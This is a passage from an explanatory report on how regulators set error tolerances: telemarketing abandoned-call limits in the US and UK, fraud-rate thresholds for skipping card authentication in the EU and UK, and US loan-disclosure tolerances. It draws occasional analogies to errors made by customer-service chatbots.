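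The statistics support the industry's complaint, but they also show that the change relaxed the standard. To stay under three per cent every day, a firm had to aim for an average well below that. The FTC conceded that there might be "some modest increase" in abandoned calls because firms could now use the full three per cent. Lengthening the measurement period without lowering the limit therefore permits more errors.

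The FTC refused a further request, to let firms average the rate across all their campaigns, as the Federal Communications Commission then allowed under its own rules. Averaging would let a firm offset a high rate in one campaign with a low rate in another. A firm that abandoned 10 per cent of 1,000 answered calls in one campaign and 2 per cent of 9,000 in another would have an overall rate of 2.8 per cent and would meet the limit. Telemarketers said they had no reason to treat any group of customers worse than another, but the FTC replied that firms had more to gain from keeping the rate low in wealthy areas than in poor ones. It defined a campaign broadly, as the offer of the same good or service for the same seller, so that a firm could not create a new campaign by rewording its script.

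### Britain's criterion of 2006

In Britain, the Communications Act 2003 forbids "persistent misuse" of a telephone network but sets no percentage. Misuse means using the network in a way that is likely to cause another person unnecessary annoyance, inconvenience or anxiety. It becomes persistent when the caller repeats it often enough to show a pattern of behaviour, or recklessness about the effect on others. The Act requires Ofcom to publish a policy on how it will use its powers and to have regard to that policy.

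In its March 2006 policy, Ofcom listed steps by call centres that it would consider when deciding whether to act. As Ofcom's *Revised statement of policy on the persistent misuse* (2008) summarises them, a firm should abandon no more than three per cent of live calls in each campaign over 24 hours, play a message, display a number that people could ring back, and let unanswered calls ring for 15 seconds. After abandoning a call, it should not ring the same number again for 72 hours unless it could guarantee that an agent would be there.

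Ofcom's limit was close to the American rule in substance, but legally it was an enforcement priority. It stated which breaches the regulator would pursue first and did not make the others lawful. Ofcom enforced it with modest fines of £32,500 to £45,000 for four companies in January 2007, and of £30,000 and £5,000 for two more in March 2008.

Complaints to BT, the largest telephone company, fell by about three-quarters after the new policy. Its nuisance calls bureau received 80,000 in January 2006, before the policy, just under 30,000 a month between June 2006 and March 2007, and about 19,400 a month between April 2007 and June 2008. Ofcom called the record promising but admitted that it had no reliable way to measure the total number of abandoned calls.

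The size and timing of the fall make it likely that the policy helped, but it is not possible to tell from the figures how much of the fall was due to the three per cent limit. The figures come from one company and start from a single month, which may have been unusually bad. Ofcom also introduced the recorded message at the same time. People who hear a company's name are less likely to report a call than people who hear silence, so complaints could have fallen even if firms had abandoned as many calls as before. Most people who receive silent calls never complain (89 per cent, according to a 2010 survey). Complaints to Ofcom itself rose, from about 6,500 about silent calls in the whole of 2009 to more than 6,800 in the first part of 2010, although some of that rise may reflect wider awareness of where to complain.

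### Counting errors that the dialler does not log

Under the 2006 criterion, firms counted the calls that their diallers abandoned for lack of an agent but missed false positives from answering machine detection. In 2008 Ofcom required firms to include a "reasoned estimate" of these false positives.

Ofcom had first suggested that firms might assume that 20 per cent of detections were wrong. Some suppliers and users of the software protested that it was far more accurate, claiming rates of 98 and even 99.5 per cent. Ofcom worked through a typical set of 1,000 calls. People answer 400 of them, of which the dialler abandons 8 for lack of an agent. The software classifies another 400 as answering machines, and 200 never connect. The abandoned call rate depends heavily on how many of the 400 calls classified as answering machines were in fact answered by people. The first and last two rows below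 apply the same method to other accuracy rates.

| Share of detections that are wrong | People cut off as "machines" | All abandoned calls | All calls that people answered | Abandoned call rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8 | 400 | 2.00 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 80 | 88 | 480 | 18.33 per cent |
| 3 per cent | 12 | 20 | 412 | 4.85 per cent |
| 2 per cent | 8 | 16 | 408 | 3.92 per cent |
| 0.5 per cent | 2 | 10 | 402 | 2.49 per cent |

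A firm that believed its abandoned call rate was two per cent could have a rate of almost five per cent, even with software that was right 97 per cent of the time. To stay within the three per cent limit in this example, the software could be wrong in only about one per cent of its detections, so the 98 per cent accuracy claimed by a supplier was not enough.

Ofcom declined to ban the software, because a ban might stop suppliers from improving it, but acknowledged that firms would find it very difficult to use without exceeding the three per cent limit. It considered this restriction proportionate given the anxiety that silent calls caused, and hoped it would push suppliers to make the software more accurate.

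Ofcom also declined to prescribe a standard error figure, because the software's accuracy varied with the campaign. Firms had to produce their own figures, and Ofcom suggested several methods. A firm could compare its connection rates with the software switched on and off, ring numbers it knew had answering machines, or listen to a range of calls. It could also, for a limited period, pass calls the software had classified as machines to agents and count how many people had answered.

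Two years later Ofcom set out how to run a credible test. It preferred recordings of real calls from the moment the phone started ringing, which staff could replay and check. It was warier of having agents check calls as they came in, because this could disturb the process under test. Samples had to cover different times of day and days of the week and be large enough for 95 per cent confidence. A firm had to test again whenever it changed its settings, or its calling data changed enough to affect accuracy. Ofcom would not accept a manufacturer's figure as the only evidence, because the age of the people called, the type of phone and the background noise all affected the result.

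The 2010 revision also corrected an arithmetic mistake. Ofcom's method had expressed false positives as a share of the calls that the software classified as machines, but only calls that people answer can produce a false positive. If the software misclassifies 3 per cent of people and 400 people answer, it cuts off 12 of them, whether the campaign also reaches 400 machines or 800. Under the old method, a firm that applied 3 per cent to 800 detections would have reported 24. After respondents to its consultation raised the problem, Ofcom told firms to express the estimate as a share of live calls. The regulator and the industry had used the old formula for two years, although it was valid only if the mix of people and machines stayed the same.

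Some firms avoided the problem by switching the software off. One respondent told Ofcom that these firms had also shortened their ring times to the minimum of 15 seconds, because many voicemail services pick up after 18 to 20. Some people then answered just as the dialler hung up, so they heard silence and the dialler logged an unanswered call. In one company's preliminary test, such calls made up 0.8 per cent of live calls. Ofcom's only remedy was to suggest that firms let the phone ring for longer.

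### A limit for each household

Even an accurate rate does not show who receives the errors. An analysis of complaints for Ofcom found that, among complainants who mentioned how often the calls came, 72 per cent were getting two or more silent calls a day from the same company, and some were getting ten or more. Ofcom estimated that repeated silent calls affected about two million people.

A firm could meet a limit on its average rate by abandoning only one per cent of its calls, and still ring the same pensioner six times in a day because its software misclassified her voice each time. From February 2011 Ofcom therefore added a rule that, once the software had classified a call as reaching an answering machine, the firm could not ring that number again on the same calendar day unless it guaranteed that an agent would be available.

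Firms objected that they normally tried each customer once in the morning, once in the afternoon and once in the evening. Debt collectors said that customers would fall further behind with payments, and others wanted exemptions for deliveries and for customers who had asked for a call back. Ofcom refused them all, reasoning that someone who hears silence cannot know the purpose of the call. Some consumer groups and a few firms wanted Ofcom to ban the software. But Ofcom gave firms four months to comply instead of two, and it dropped its first proposal of a rolling 24 hours, under which a firm that reached a machine at six on Monday evening could not have used the software on that number again until Wednesday morning.

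The daily rule works without anyone knowing how accurate the software is, because it limits the harm from any wrong detection. It also suits errors that recur for the same person, which a percentage limit handles badly.

### Ofcom disowns the three per cent

In December 2015 Ofcom proposed a stricter policy. It suggested that three instances of misuse might be enough to count as persistent. It would give higher priority to firms whose abandoned call rate reached three per cent, but it did not rule out action against firms below that rate. Of the 56 responses it received, 23 asked for a greater margin for error.

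The industry replied that three abandoned calls out of many thousands could not reasonably be "persistent", and that no firm using a predictive dialler could avoid making three. It argued that firms would have to cut their rates below three per cent, perhaps to zero, which would in effect ban the diallers and cost more than the benefit to consumers. It also said that an abandoned call with a recorded message did far less harm than a silent one. Some respondents asked Ofcom to promise not to act against anyone below three per cent, and some spoke of "compliant" abandoned calls.

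Ofcom removed the three per cent figure in *Persistent Misuse* (2016) and did not replace it with another rate. The policy was published on 20 December 2016 and took effect on 1 March 2017. Parliament had prohibited persistent misuse, so the regulator could not permit "a certain amount of unlawful activity". It also could not "fetter" its discretion, which in administrative law means binding itself in advance and so no longer considering each case on its facts. Ofcom had used the figure only to decide which cases to take first, but acknowledged that it seemed to have misled people into believing that calls below it were lawful.

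Firms had some excuse for the misunderstanding. In 2008 Ofcom wrote that the rate "shall be no more than three per cent" and called failure to comply a serious act of persistent misuse. In 2010 it said its approach allowed the industry "some margin of error". Yet a careful lawyer would have seen that both documents also presented the figure as a guide to enforcement, and that the 2008 text said even a single abandoned call could cause unnecessary annoyance. Call centre managers simply used the three per cent figure when setting their diallers.

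Whether Ofcom was right about the law depends on who wrote the ban. The FTC wrote the American ban on abandoned calls under a statute that told it to define abusive telemarketing, so it could also write an exception. Ofcom enforces a ban that Parliament wrote, so it can choose which offenders to pursue but cannot make their calls lawful. Any regulator that enforces a general statutory ban, such as the ban on misleading customers, is in Ofcom's position. A promise to tolerate a small error rate would give a firm little protection if a court or another claimant could still treat each error as a breach.

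Ofcom's argument has a weakness, because the Act prohibits misuse only if it is persistent and annoyance only if it is unnecessary. Ofcom could have issued guidance that, in its view, a firm below a certain rate was unlikely to meet that definition. This would have interpreted the ban without permitting anything Parliament had prohibited, and the courts could still have disagreed. Ofcom preferred to judge each case separately. It also gave policy reasons, chiefly the large number of calls that people still received and complained about.

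### What the 2016 policy lets through

Ofcom accepted that three occurrences were not enough by themselves to show persistent misuse. Its investigators normally examine six to 12 weeks. They are more likely to find misuse persistent if it occurs throughout that period, or at different points in it, at levels too high to put down to "accidental human error, isolated agent misbehaviour or one-off technical errors". They may also find it persistent if the firm repeated it in a way that showed disregard for the risk to consumers.

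So a firm whose dialler fails for one afternoon has probably not broken the law. This leniency comes from the statute's own definition of a breach, so Ofcom did not have to permit anything. It offers much less to a firm that sets its dialler to abandon one per cent of calls every day, because that is a deliberate pattern. Under a rule of this kind, a chatbot that misled one customer in 1,000, week after week, would put its operator in a similar position, while a chatbot that gave wrong answers for a single morning after a faulty update might not put its operator in breach.

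Ofcom's policy still includes a formula for the abandoned call rate, but the rate is now one of several factors in deciding which cases to pursue. For each calendar day, the formula divides abandoned calls by the sum of abandoned calls and calls that reach an agent. An abandoned call now means one in which the person hears a recorded message, or would have heard it if they had not hung up first. Silent calls are a separate category and are not counted. In Ofcom's 2008 example, the firm with 80 false positives had a rate of 18.33 per cent. Under the 2016 formula its rate would be 2 per cent, because all 80 were silent calls.

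Ofcom made silent calls its top priority and said that callers should not make them at all, so counting them towards an average would have made little sense. But the change in definition alone makes rates after March 2017 look better than earlier ones. The formula also lets firms leave out their estimate of calls abandoned to answering machines, which can halve the rate in a campaign where half of the calls reach machines.

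Without a fixed figure, the firm's procedures matter more. When deciding which cases to take, Ofcom may consider whether the firm tested its dialling system after each change, put competent people in charge of it, matched dialling speed to the number of agents and monitored their work. A firm that hires an outside call centre has to check what the contractor does and cannot rely on the contract alone. A firm should keep records for at least six months, and one that cannot produce them when there are reasonable grounds for suspicion will very probably face action. Good procedures make a case less urgent but are not a defence. The maximum penalty is £2 million, up from £50,000 for each contravention before 2010.

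Ofcom accepted that firms abandoning three per cent of their calls might face significant costs if they tried to lower that rate, though it regarded its research into those costs as only a rough guide. It gave them no extra time to adapt because it judged that the new policy did not differ substantially from that of 2010.

Both positions appear to have lasted into 2026. The FTC has amended the Telemarketing Sales Rule since 2008 but seems to have kept the limit of three per cent over 30 days. In Britain, Ofcom does not appear to have replaced the 2016 policy or restored a numerical limit. An American call centre can therefore still plan its staffing around a fixed limit, while a British one has to judge how few abandoned calls it must make to avoid enforcement action.

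## Card payments: fraud rates that decide when a bank may skip authentication

The American limit on abandoned calls does not compensate the people who receive them. European payments law also allows a certain rate of failure, but it requires firms to pay for each one. A bank with a low enough fraud rate may accept some online card payments without checking who is paying. If a thief makes one of those payments, the bank generally has to refund the customer in full.

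### Two proofs of identity

A 2015 EU directive, PSD2, requires banks and other payment providers to apply strong customer authentication (SCA) when a customer pays electronically. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets out the detailed rules, which have applied since September 2019. The customer must supply at least two independent pieces of evidence, drawn from things the customer knows (such as a password), has (such as a phone) or is (such as a fingerprint). For an online payment, these produce a code that works once, for one amount and one payee, so a thief who intercepts it cannot use it to pay anyone else. The provider must block further attempts after no more than five failures in a row.

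Customers may give up on a purchase when asked to authenticate, so the regulation lets providers skip the check in certain cases. Examples are online payments of up to €30, within a cumulative limit, and repeat payments of the same amount to the same payee. Most of these exemptions depend only on the payment. The Article 18 exemption, for payments that the provider's own analysis rates as low risk, also depends on the provider's fraud rate.

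### The conditions in Article 18

A provider may skip authentication for a remote payment, such as one made on a website, if it meets three conditions:

1. Its fraud rate for that type of payment is no higher than a reference rate in the regulation's annex.
2. The payment is no larger than the ceiling attached to that rate.
3. A real-time check finds none of six warning signs: abnormal spending, unusual information about the customer's device, malware, a known fraud scenario, an abnormal location for the customer, or a high-risk location for the payee.

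| Largest payment that may skip authentication | Reference fraud rate, card payments | Reference fraud rate, credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13 per cent | 0.015 per cent |
| €250 | 0.06 per cent | 0.01 per cent |
| €500 | 0.01 per cent | 0.005 per cent |

The exemption is not available above €500 at any fraud rate. If card fraud were exactly at each band's reference rate, a provider would expect to lose about 13 cents on a €100 payment, 15 cents on a €250 payment and 5 cents on a €500 payment, so the top band is much stricter than the other two.

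The provider must also combine the customer's spending history and other factors into a risk score for each payment. The regulation does not specify a model or how accurate the scores must be. An auditor must examine the model, the method and the reported fraud rates every year. The auditor must come from outside the firm in the first year and at least every third year after that. The main test of the model is how much fraud the provider still has.

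### From fraud to permission

The fraud rate for a type of remote payment is the value of the provider's unauthorised or fraudulent payments of that type, divided by the total value of its payments of that type. The total includes both payments that customers authenticated and those that skipped authentication under an exemption for remote payments. Stolen money counts as fraud even if the provider later recovers it.

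The regulation describes the fraud rate calculation as "rolling quarterly", which left firms unsure whether to repeat it every day. The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that drafted the standards, clarified in a published answer, *Transaction Risk Analysis (TRA) exemption*, that the calculation is done once per calendar quarter.

Suppose a provider handles €1 billion of remote card payments in a quarter and €500,000 of them are fraudulent. Its fraud rate is 0.05 per cent, which is below 0.06 per cent, so it may exempt low-risk payments of up to €250 from authentication. To exempt payments of up to €500, it would have to cut fraud to €100,000.

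If fraud rises to €700,000 in the next quarter on the same turnover, the rate is 0.07 per cent. The provider must immediately tell its national regulator and explain how it will bring the rate down. If the rate is above 0.06 per cent again in the following quarter, the provider must stop exempting payments between €100 and €250. It may still exempt smaller ones, because 0.07 per cent is within their limit of 0.13 per cent. It can resume exempting the larger payments after one quarter at or below 0.06 per cent, once it has notified the regulator and supplied evidence.

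A provider whose fraud rate is too high presumably has one quarter's grace before it loses the exemption. Article 18, read alone, appears to end the exemption at once, but the two-quarter rule in Article 20 would then have little purpose. The grace period matters most to small firms. A provider with €10 million of remote card payments in a quarter reaches the 0.01 per cent limit with €1,000 of fraud, which could be two stolen payments of €500. The grace period lets it keep the exemption after one unlucky quarter, much as the FTC's move from a one-day to a 30-day measurement period helped telemarketers with short calling lists.

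### Disputed points in the calculation

Firms disagreed about whether to calculate a separate fraud rate for each band of payment sizes. The EBA's *Calculation of fraud rates in relation to Exemption Threshold Values (ETVs)* requires a single rate for all remote card payments. The questioner had warned that this would make the exemption much harder to use for larger payments. Under the EBA's reading, a provider with little fraud on €400 payments still cannot exempt them if fraud on €40 payments pushes its single rate too high.

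A single rate for all payments can also be low when fraud among the exempted ones is high. Suppose customers authenticate €900 million of a provider's payments, with €270,000 of fraud, and another €100 million skip authentication, with €250,000 of fraud. The overall rate is 0.052 per cent, within the limit for payments up to €250, but the rate among the exempted payments is 0.25 per cent.

The European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* puts the 2024 fraud rate at about 0.08 to 0.09 per cent for remote card payments exempted from authentication as low risk, compared with 0.033 per cent for all card payments. The overall rate is lower partly because it includes payments in shops, where fraud is rarer. The low-risk exemption accounted for about 29 per cent of remote card payments made without authentication.

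The payments rule therefore permits the kind of averaging that the FTC refused to allow telemarketers. Averaging probably does less harm here, because a customer whose payment was badly protected can still claim the money back.

A card payment involves two providers: the issuer, which is the customer's bank, and the acquirer, which handles payments for the shop. Either can apply the exemption. According to the EBA's *Criteria for the application of the transaction risk analysis (TRA) exemption*, only the provider that applies it needs a low enough fraud rate. The issuer makes the final decision and can insist on authentication, or decline the payment if authentication is not technically possible.

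The issuer and the acquirer must each count all the fraud on payments they handle, whichever of them skipped the check. The person who asked the EBA about this argued that the rule would penalise issuers for acquirers' decisions and give issuers a reason to refuse acquirers' exemptions. In *Transaction risk analysis (TRA) exemption*, the EBA kept to the wording of the regulation, which covers all remote payments. One advantage is that neither provider can lower its own rate by blaming the other.

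Customers sometimes notice a theft weeks later, after the quarter has closed. A national regulator asked whether such fraud counts in the quarter of the payment or the quarter in which the provider recorded it. Using the payment date without revising past figures, it said, would leave late discoveries out of every quarter, but it thought constant revision "hardly practicable". In *Criteria for selecting the operations to be included in the calculation*, the EBA nevertheless chose the payment date and told providers to reassess the earlier quarter. If the provider with €1 billion of payments closed a quarter with €590,000 of known fraud, its rate would be 0.059 per cent. Another €20,000 discovered a month later would raise it to 0.061 per cent, and the provider would have to report that it had exceeded the limit.

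### Where the reference rates came from

In 2019 Martin Sweeney used EU access-to-documents rules to ask the EBA for all the data behind the card rates. According to the published correspondence, *PSD2 RTS* (2019), the EBA sent him its email exchange with European Commission officials and later confirmed that it had evaluated no other data. The officials had mentioned trying to contact Amazon about its fraud rate, but the EBA received no reply from the company.

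The EBA had, however, set the rates below what the industry was achieving at the time, whereas the three per cent limit on abandoned calls largely followed what good call centres could already manage. The regulation required the EBA to review the rates by March 2021. The version in force in September 2023 still contained the original figures.

This is thin evidence for limits that apply across the EU. But an error in the figures matters less than it would without refunds, because providers pay for the extra fraud if the limits are too loose. If the limits are too tight, more customers have to authenticate their payments.

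### Who bears the loss

Under PSD2, the customer's provider must refund an unauthorised payment, and if it did not require strong authentication, the customer bears no loss unless he or she acted fraudulently. In a non-binding answer in the EBA's *Liability for fraud when SCA exemption used*, Commission officials add that if the shop's provider applied the exemption, it must reimburse the customer's provider. They did not separately address the questioner's other question, about who pays if both providers choose to skip authentication. Providers can agree different terms with business customers.

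The provider must refund a fraudulent payment whether or not it did anything wrong. If a thief makes a payment that meets the conditions of Article 18, the provider has broken no authentication rule but still owes the customer the money. If the provider skips authentication after losing the right to the exemption, it owes the same refund and has also broken the rule. The tolerated fraud rate therefore affects whether there is a breach, but not the customer's right to a refund.

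A customer whose payment skipped authentication can be in a stronger legal position than one whose payment was authenticated. A bank may argue that the customer authorised an authenticated payment or was grossly negligent, but if authentication was skipped, the bank has to show that the customer acted fraudulently.

A regulator cannot assume that customers receive every refund the law requires. Customers bore 38 per cent of losses from card fraud in 2024, according to the EBA and ECB. Their share was above 70 per cent in Slovakia, Slovenia, Hungary and Lithuania, while in Ireland providers bore more than 80 per cent. The two institutions suggest that restrictive national interpretations of "authorisation" and "gross negligence" may be part of the reason. The figures combine authenticated and unauthenticated payments, in shops and online, so they cannot be used to work out how often a bank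 refuses a refund after skipping authentication.

### Britain drops the numbers for contactless cards

Britain inherited the EU rules, and its version of the exemption, the Financial Conduct Authority's *Article 18 Transaction risk analysis*, still has reference fraud rates for online payments. The FCA, which regulates how British financial firms treat their customers, has taken a different approach to contactless payments in shops. Until March 2026, a customer could pay up to £100 without a PIN, but had to authenticate after spending £300 in total or making five payments in a row.

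In *Contactless Payment Limits* (March 2025), the FCA considered copying the online model, so that a provider could set higher limits if its fraud stayed below a reference rate. The rule it adopted contains no reference rate and, since 19 March 2026, has let a provider skip authentication for any contactless payment it has reasonably identified as low risk. The provider may set its own limits on the size or number of payments, or have none.

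Guidance in the FCA's *Handbook Notice No 136* (2025) tells providers to consider their overall fraud rate for in-person contactless payments. A "significant increase" in that rate could indicate that a provider is exempting payments that do not qualify. The FCA did not define "significant".

Of 155 public responses to the consultation, 84 per cent opposed the plan. In the earlier exercise, 78 per cent of public respondents had wanted to keep the existing limits. Many feared more fraud, and consumer groups worried especially about vulnerable customers. Industry respondents generally supported the change, though several wanted a common limit so that shoppers and retailers would not have to deal with a different one for each bank.

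The FCA replied that most objections depended on firms raising or removing their limits, which it thought unlikely in the short term. It added that firms would still have to refund unauthorised payments, so they would still want to prevent fraud. It delayed the change by three months, strengthened its guidance on vulnerable customers, and told firms to consider letting customers set their own limits. Most large banks already offered this, but fewer than 1 per cent of customers who could change their limit had done so. When the rule took effect, the trade body UK Finance told cardholders that most would see no immediate change. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that any firm that does change its limits must tell customers clearly.

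The FCA's reply is reasonable about the near future, but it does not address the objection to the rule, which is that firms may raise their limits later. In the regulator's worst-case estimate, reported by Payment Expert (2025), limits would rise to £150 for one payment and £450 in total, and contactless fraud could grow by up to £31.3 million a year.

That increase would start from a low level. The FCA's *Proposed contactless changes could increase convenience for consumers* (2025) cites an estimate of 1.3p of fraud for every £100 of contactless spending, or 0.013 per cent, against 6p for all unauthorised fraud. The FCA could therefore have set a numerical ceiling well above the current rate. Without one, a provider does not know in advance how much fraud would make it lose the exemption, and the FCA would have to prove that a particular provider's judgement of risk was unreasonable. Ofcom's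 removal of the three per cent figure left call centres with similar uncertainty.

### The EU's Payment Services Regulation

The EU is also replacing PSD2. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a new Payment Services Regulation in November 2025, and the final compromise text dates from April 2026. The text keeps strong customer authentication and leaves the details of the exemptions to technical standards that the EBA will draft, so the reference fraud rates could change without new legislation.

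The agreement makes a larger change to refunds. Under PSD2, a bank usually need not refund a customer who was tricked into approving a payment, because the law treats the payment as authorised. Under the agreement, customers deceived by someone posing as their own bank have a right to a refund if they report the fraud to the police and tell the bank. Authentication does little against this kind of fraud, because the customer completes the check. This kind of fraud is probably one reason customers bore about 85 per cent of the losses from fraudulent credit transfers in 2024.

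### Why a tolerated rate works for card fraud

A cardholder who finds an unfamiliar €80 charge on a statement can see that something went wrong and how much it cost. The prospect of a refund gives the cardholder a reason to tell the bank. The report that starts the refund also adds the payment to the bank's fraud rate, so the regulator gets a fairly complete count without sampling. Most recipients of silent calls never complained, so complaints could not provide a similar count.

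Because the harm is a sum of money, the provider can also repair most of it. Refunding €80 returns what the thief took, though it does not make up for the time and worry. Counting fraud by value gives a €400 theft five times the weight of an €80 one, and it would be hard to weight errors this way if they had no monetary value.

Even if providers refunded every reported fraud, a limit on the fraud rate would still serve a purpose, because providers do not bear all the harm. Without a limit, a provider might accept losing 0.3 per cent of its turnover to thieves if skipping authentication brought in more than that in extra sales. Victims would still have the trouble of claiming, some would never check their statements, and the thieves would keep the money.

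The formula leaves out honest customers whose payments the bank blocks, and people who lose access to their money because a filter wrongly suspects them, as some Bank of America customers did. A provider can therefore lower its fraud rate by refusing more payments, both fraudulent and honest.

A language model's errors are often harder to count and compensate for than card fraud. Szabó learned from a bill that UPC had given him the wrong date. But if a chatbot wrongly tells a customer that she has no right to a refund, she may believe it and not complain, so the firm would neither count the error nor compensate her. The payments model would be much better suited to an AI agent that charges customers' accounts, because an overcharged customer can find the amount on a statement.

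## Loan disclosures and lending records: fixed tolerances and sampled checks in the United States

American law on loan disclosures mostly limits how large each error may be, whereas European card rules limit how often fraud may occur. A lender whose software understates the cost of every mortgage by $99 is within the tolerance on all of them, but if the software understates the cost by $101 on one mortgage in 1,000, the lender breaks the law on that mortgage. Congress set this tolerance in 1995, after a court let a borrower cancel her mortgage partly because of a $22 courier fee.

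### Rodash v AIB Mortgage

The Truth in Lending Act of 1968 requires lenders to state the cost of credit in a standard way, so that borrowers can compare offers. The two main figures are the finance charge, the cost of the credit in dollars, and the annual percentage rate (APR), that cost expressed as a yearly rate. A borrower who refinances a mortgage or takes out a second one can usually rescind (cancel) the new loan within three business days. If the lender gets an important disclosure wrong, the borrower may have up to three years to rescind. After a rescission, the lender has to refund the interest and fees and give up its claim on the home, but the borrower still owes the principal.

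In January 1991 Martha Rodash borrowed $102,000 against her home in Florida to pay for multiple sclerosis treatment. AIB Mortgage charged her $22 for a courier and $204 for a state tax. It listed both charges on her settlement statement but included them in the "amount financed" instead of the finance charge. She stopped paying in July, and in December her lawyer wrote to cancel the loan. The company that had bought the loan then sued to foreclose.

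In *Rodash v. AIB Mortgage Company* (1994), the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed a district court's finding of no violation and held that both charges were part of the price of the credit. Under its earlier decisions, "even minute deviations" from the rules made a lender liable, and a borrower did not have to show that anyone had misled her. The court wanted to stop lenders from hiding the cost of credit among other items, where a borrower comparing finance charges would miss it.

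The two charges came to $226, or 0.22 per cent of the loan, and were only part of the case. At the closing, AIB also gave Rodash a printed form stating that she chose not to cancel. She signed it on the day she received the notice of her right to cancel. The court held that the form would confuse any reasonable borrower, and that this alone was enough to rule in her favour. Members of Congress later discussed the case almost entirely as a dispute about a courier fee.

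### Class actions and the 1995 amendments

Many lenders had classified such fees the way AIB had, so borrowers across the industry had similar claims. By April 1995 lawyers had filed nearly 50 class actions, almost all seeking rescission. The Congressional Record (1995) reprints some of the lawyers' advertisements for clients. One Massachusetts law firm took names from public property records and told homeowners that anyone who had paid for overnight mail was probably entitled to damages.

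Representative Marge Roukema told the House that Americans had refinanced 11.8 million loans since 1991, and that rescinding them could cost $217 billion. That is about $18,400 a loan, and reaching that total would require every refinanced loan to be defective and every borrower to cancel. Her colleague Henry Gonzalez pointed out that no court had yet decided any of the class actions.

Congress first barred courts from certifying these class actions until October 1995. It then passed the *Truth in Lending Act Amendments of 1995*, which took certain fees out of the finance charge and raised the tolerance for understating the charge from $10 to $100. The amendments set a $200 tolerance for most loans made before they passed. In return, Congress doubled the maximum statutory damages in an individual mortgage case to $2,000. A borrower can claim these damages without proving a loss.

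Supporters argued that the mistakes were harmless. In the debate printed in the Congressional Record as *Truth in Lending Act Amendments of 1995* (1995), Representative Jim Leach stressed that lenders had disclosed all the fees and had only put them in the wrong category. Another member had said in April that nobody read the forms at a closing. Gonzalez, who supported the compromise, had warned that lenders would stop making accurate disclosures if penalties were too weak.

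The House banking committee's original bill would have ended rescission for a whole class of loans, however serious the violation, but Senate negotiators restored it. Senator Paul Sarbanes also warned in the Congressional Record (1995) that the tolerance did not entitle a lender to charge $100 for a delivery that cost $30. The statute, however, applies the tolerance based only on the size of the error, regardless of its cause.

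### The tolerances now

The APR tolerance is older. The Federal Reserve Board's *Truth in Lending; Calculation and Disclosure of Annual Percentage Rates* introduced it in 1979 to replace a rounding rule, and the eCFR's *Determination of annual percentage rate* gives the current version.

| Figure the lender discloses | Error that still counts as accurate |
|---|---|
| APR on an ordinary loan | One-eighth of a percentage point either way |
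| APR on a loan with irregular payments or several advances | One-quarter of a percentage point either way |
| Finance charge on a mortgage, in a claim for damages | Up to $100 too low, or any amount too high |
| Finance charge, when the borrower wants to rescind | Up to half of 1 per cent of the loan too low (at least $100), or 1 per cent for some refinancings without new borrowing |
| Finance charge, when the borrower wants to rescind after foreclosure has begun | Up to $35 too low |

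The tolerance is wider for rescission than for damages because rescission costs the lender far more. It is narrowest for borrowers in foreclosure, who may otherwise lose their homes. On a loan of Rodash's size, a lender could understate the finance charge by $510 before the error gave the borrower a right to rescind, but by only $35 once foreclosure had begun.

Rodash was facing foreclosure, so her $226 would still have exceeded the limit. But the amendments also excluded some taxes that a borrower must pay before the mortgage can be recorded. If that exclusion covers the Florida tax, only the $22 courier fee remains, which is within the tolerance. She would probably still have won over the confusing form, because the amendments protect a lender's choice of form only if the lender otherwise complied with the notice rules.

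The lawsuit ended in a settlement, according to American Banker's *Rodash relief*. The appeals court considered courier fees again in another case in 1996, and the Florida District Court of Appeal (1997) interpreted that decision as a retreat from *Rodash*.

The Federal Reserve Board's *Truth in Lending* (1996), which put the amendments into the Board's rules, confirmed that a lender within the tolerance has no civil or administrative liability. Congress could give lenders this protection because it had written the ban itself, whereas Ofcom could not give it to call centres.

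Under the APR rule, a mistake in the APR or finance charge is also not in itself a violation if it resulted from an error in a calculation tool that the lender used in good faith. To qualify, the lender must promptly stop using the tool for disclosures on discovering the error and notify the CFPB in writing. This provision could excuse thousands of wrong disclosures from one faulty program.

### Zero for some fees and 10 per cent for others

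Lenders must also estimate a mortgage applicant's closing costs, the fees due when the loan is completed. Under the CFPB's *Federal Mortgage Disclosure Requirements Under the Truth in Lending Act (Regulation Z)* (2018), an estimate is in good faith if the borrower pays no more than the estimated amount, with some exceptions. The limit depends on the type of fee:

- The lender's own fees, and fees for services whose provider the borrower may not choose, cannot rise at all unless circumstances change in ways the rule recognises.
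- Government recording fees, and fees for services from providers on the lender's list, may rise by up to 10 per cent in total.
- Costs such as home insurance may rise by any amount, as long as the lender used the best information reasonably available.

Suppose a lender estimates $200 for recording, $500 for a title search and $300 for a settlement agent, all in the 10 per cent group. The total may rise to $1,100, so the title search alone can rise by 20 per cent, to $600, if the other two fees stay the same. Under the official interpretation, as quoted by BankersOnline, even a fee that the lender left off the estimate can be acceptable if the total stays within the limit. Unlike averaging across telemarketing campaigns, averaging across fees does not shift harm from one customer to another, because the same borrower pays them all.

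The rule is strictest about prices that the lender controls. A shop also controls its refund terms and delivery charges, so a similar rule for chatbots would allow no errors on these subjects, which customers ask about most.

If the fees exceed the limit, the lender can refund the excess within 60 days of closing, and the law then treats its estimate as compliant. Bankers call this a "tolerance cure" (ABA Banking Journal, *Compliance question of the month*, 2024). Under EU law, by contrast, a refund could at most have reduced UPC's fine.

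These rules may change. In July 2026 the CFPB asked for comments on the rules for mortgage disclosures and the right to rescind a refinancing, including whether they raise costs and limit access to credit (Wolak 2026, *CFPB seeks input on mortgage disclosures and TRID rules*). The request followed an executive order of 13 March on access to mortgage credit.

### The defence for bona fide errors

A lender whose error exceeds the tolerance can still escape liability because of how the error happened. Under the U.S. Code (2019), it must show three things:

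1. It did not intend the violation.
2. The violation resulted from a bona fide (genuine) error.
3. The error occurred even though the lender maintained "procedures reasonably adapted to avoid any such error".

The lender has to prove by a preponderance of the evidence that all three are true, meaning more likely than not. The defence applies to claims for damages and for rescission. The statute's non-exhaustive list of examples covers clerical, calculation, computer malfunction and programming, and printing errors. The defence does not cover errors of legal judgment about what the Act requires.

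Under such a rule, UPC could have defended its typing error by showing that it had a sensible system for checking dates. AIB would have had more trouble, because it wrongly thought that a courier fee was not legally a finance charge.

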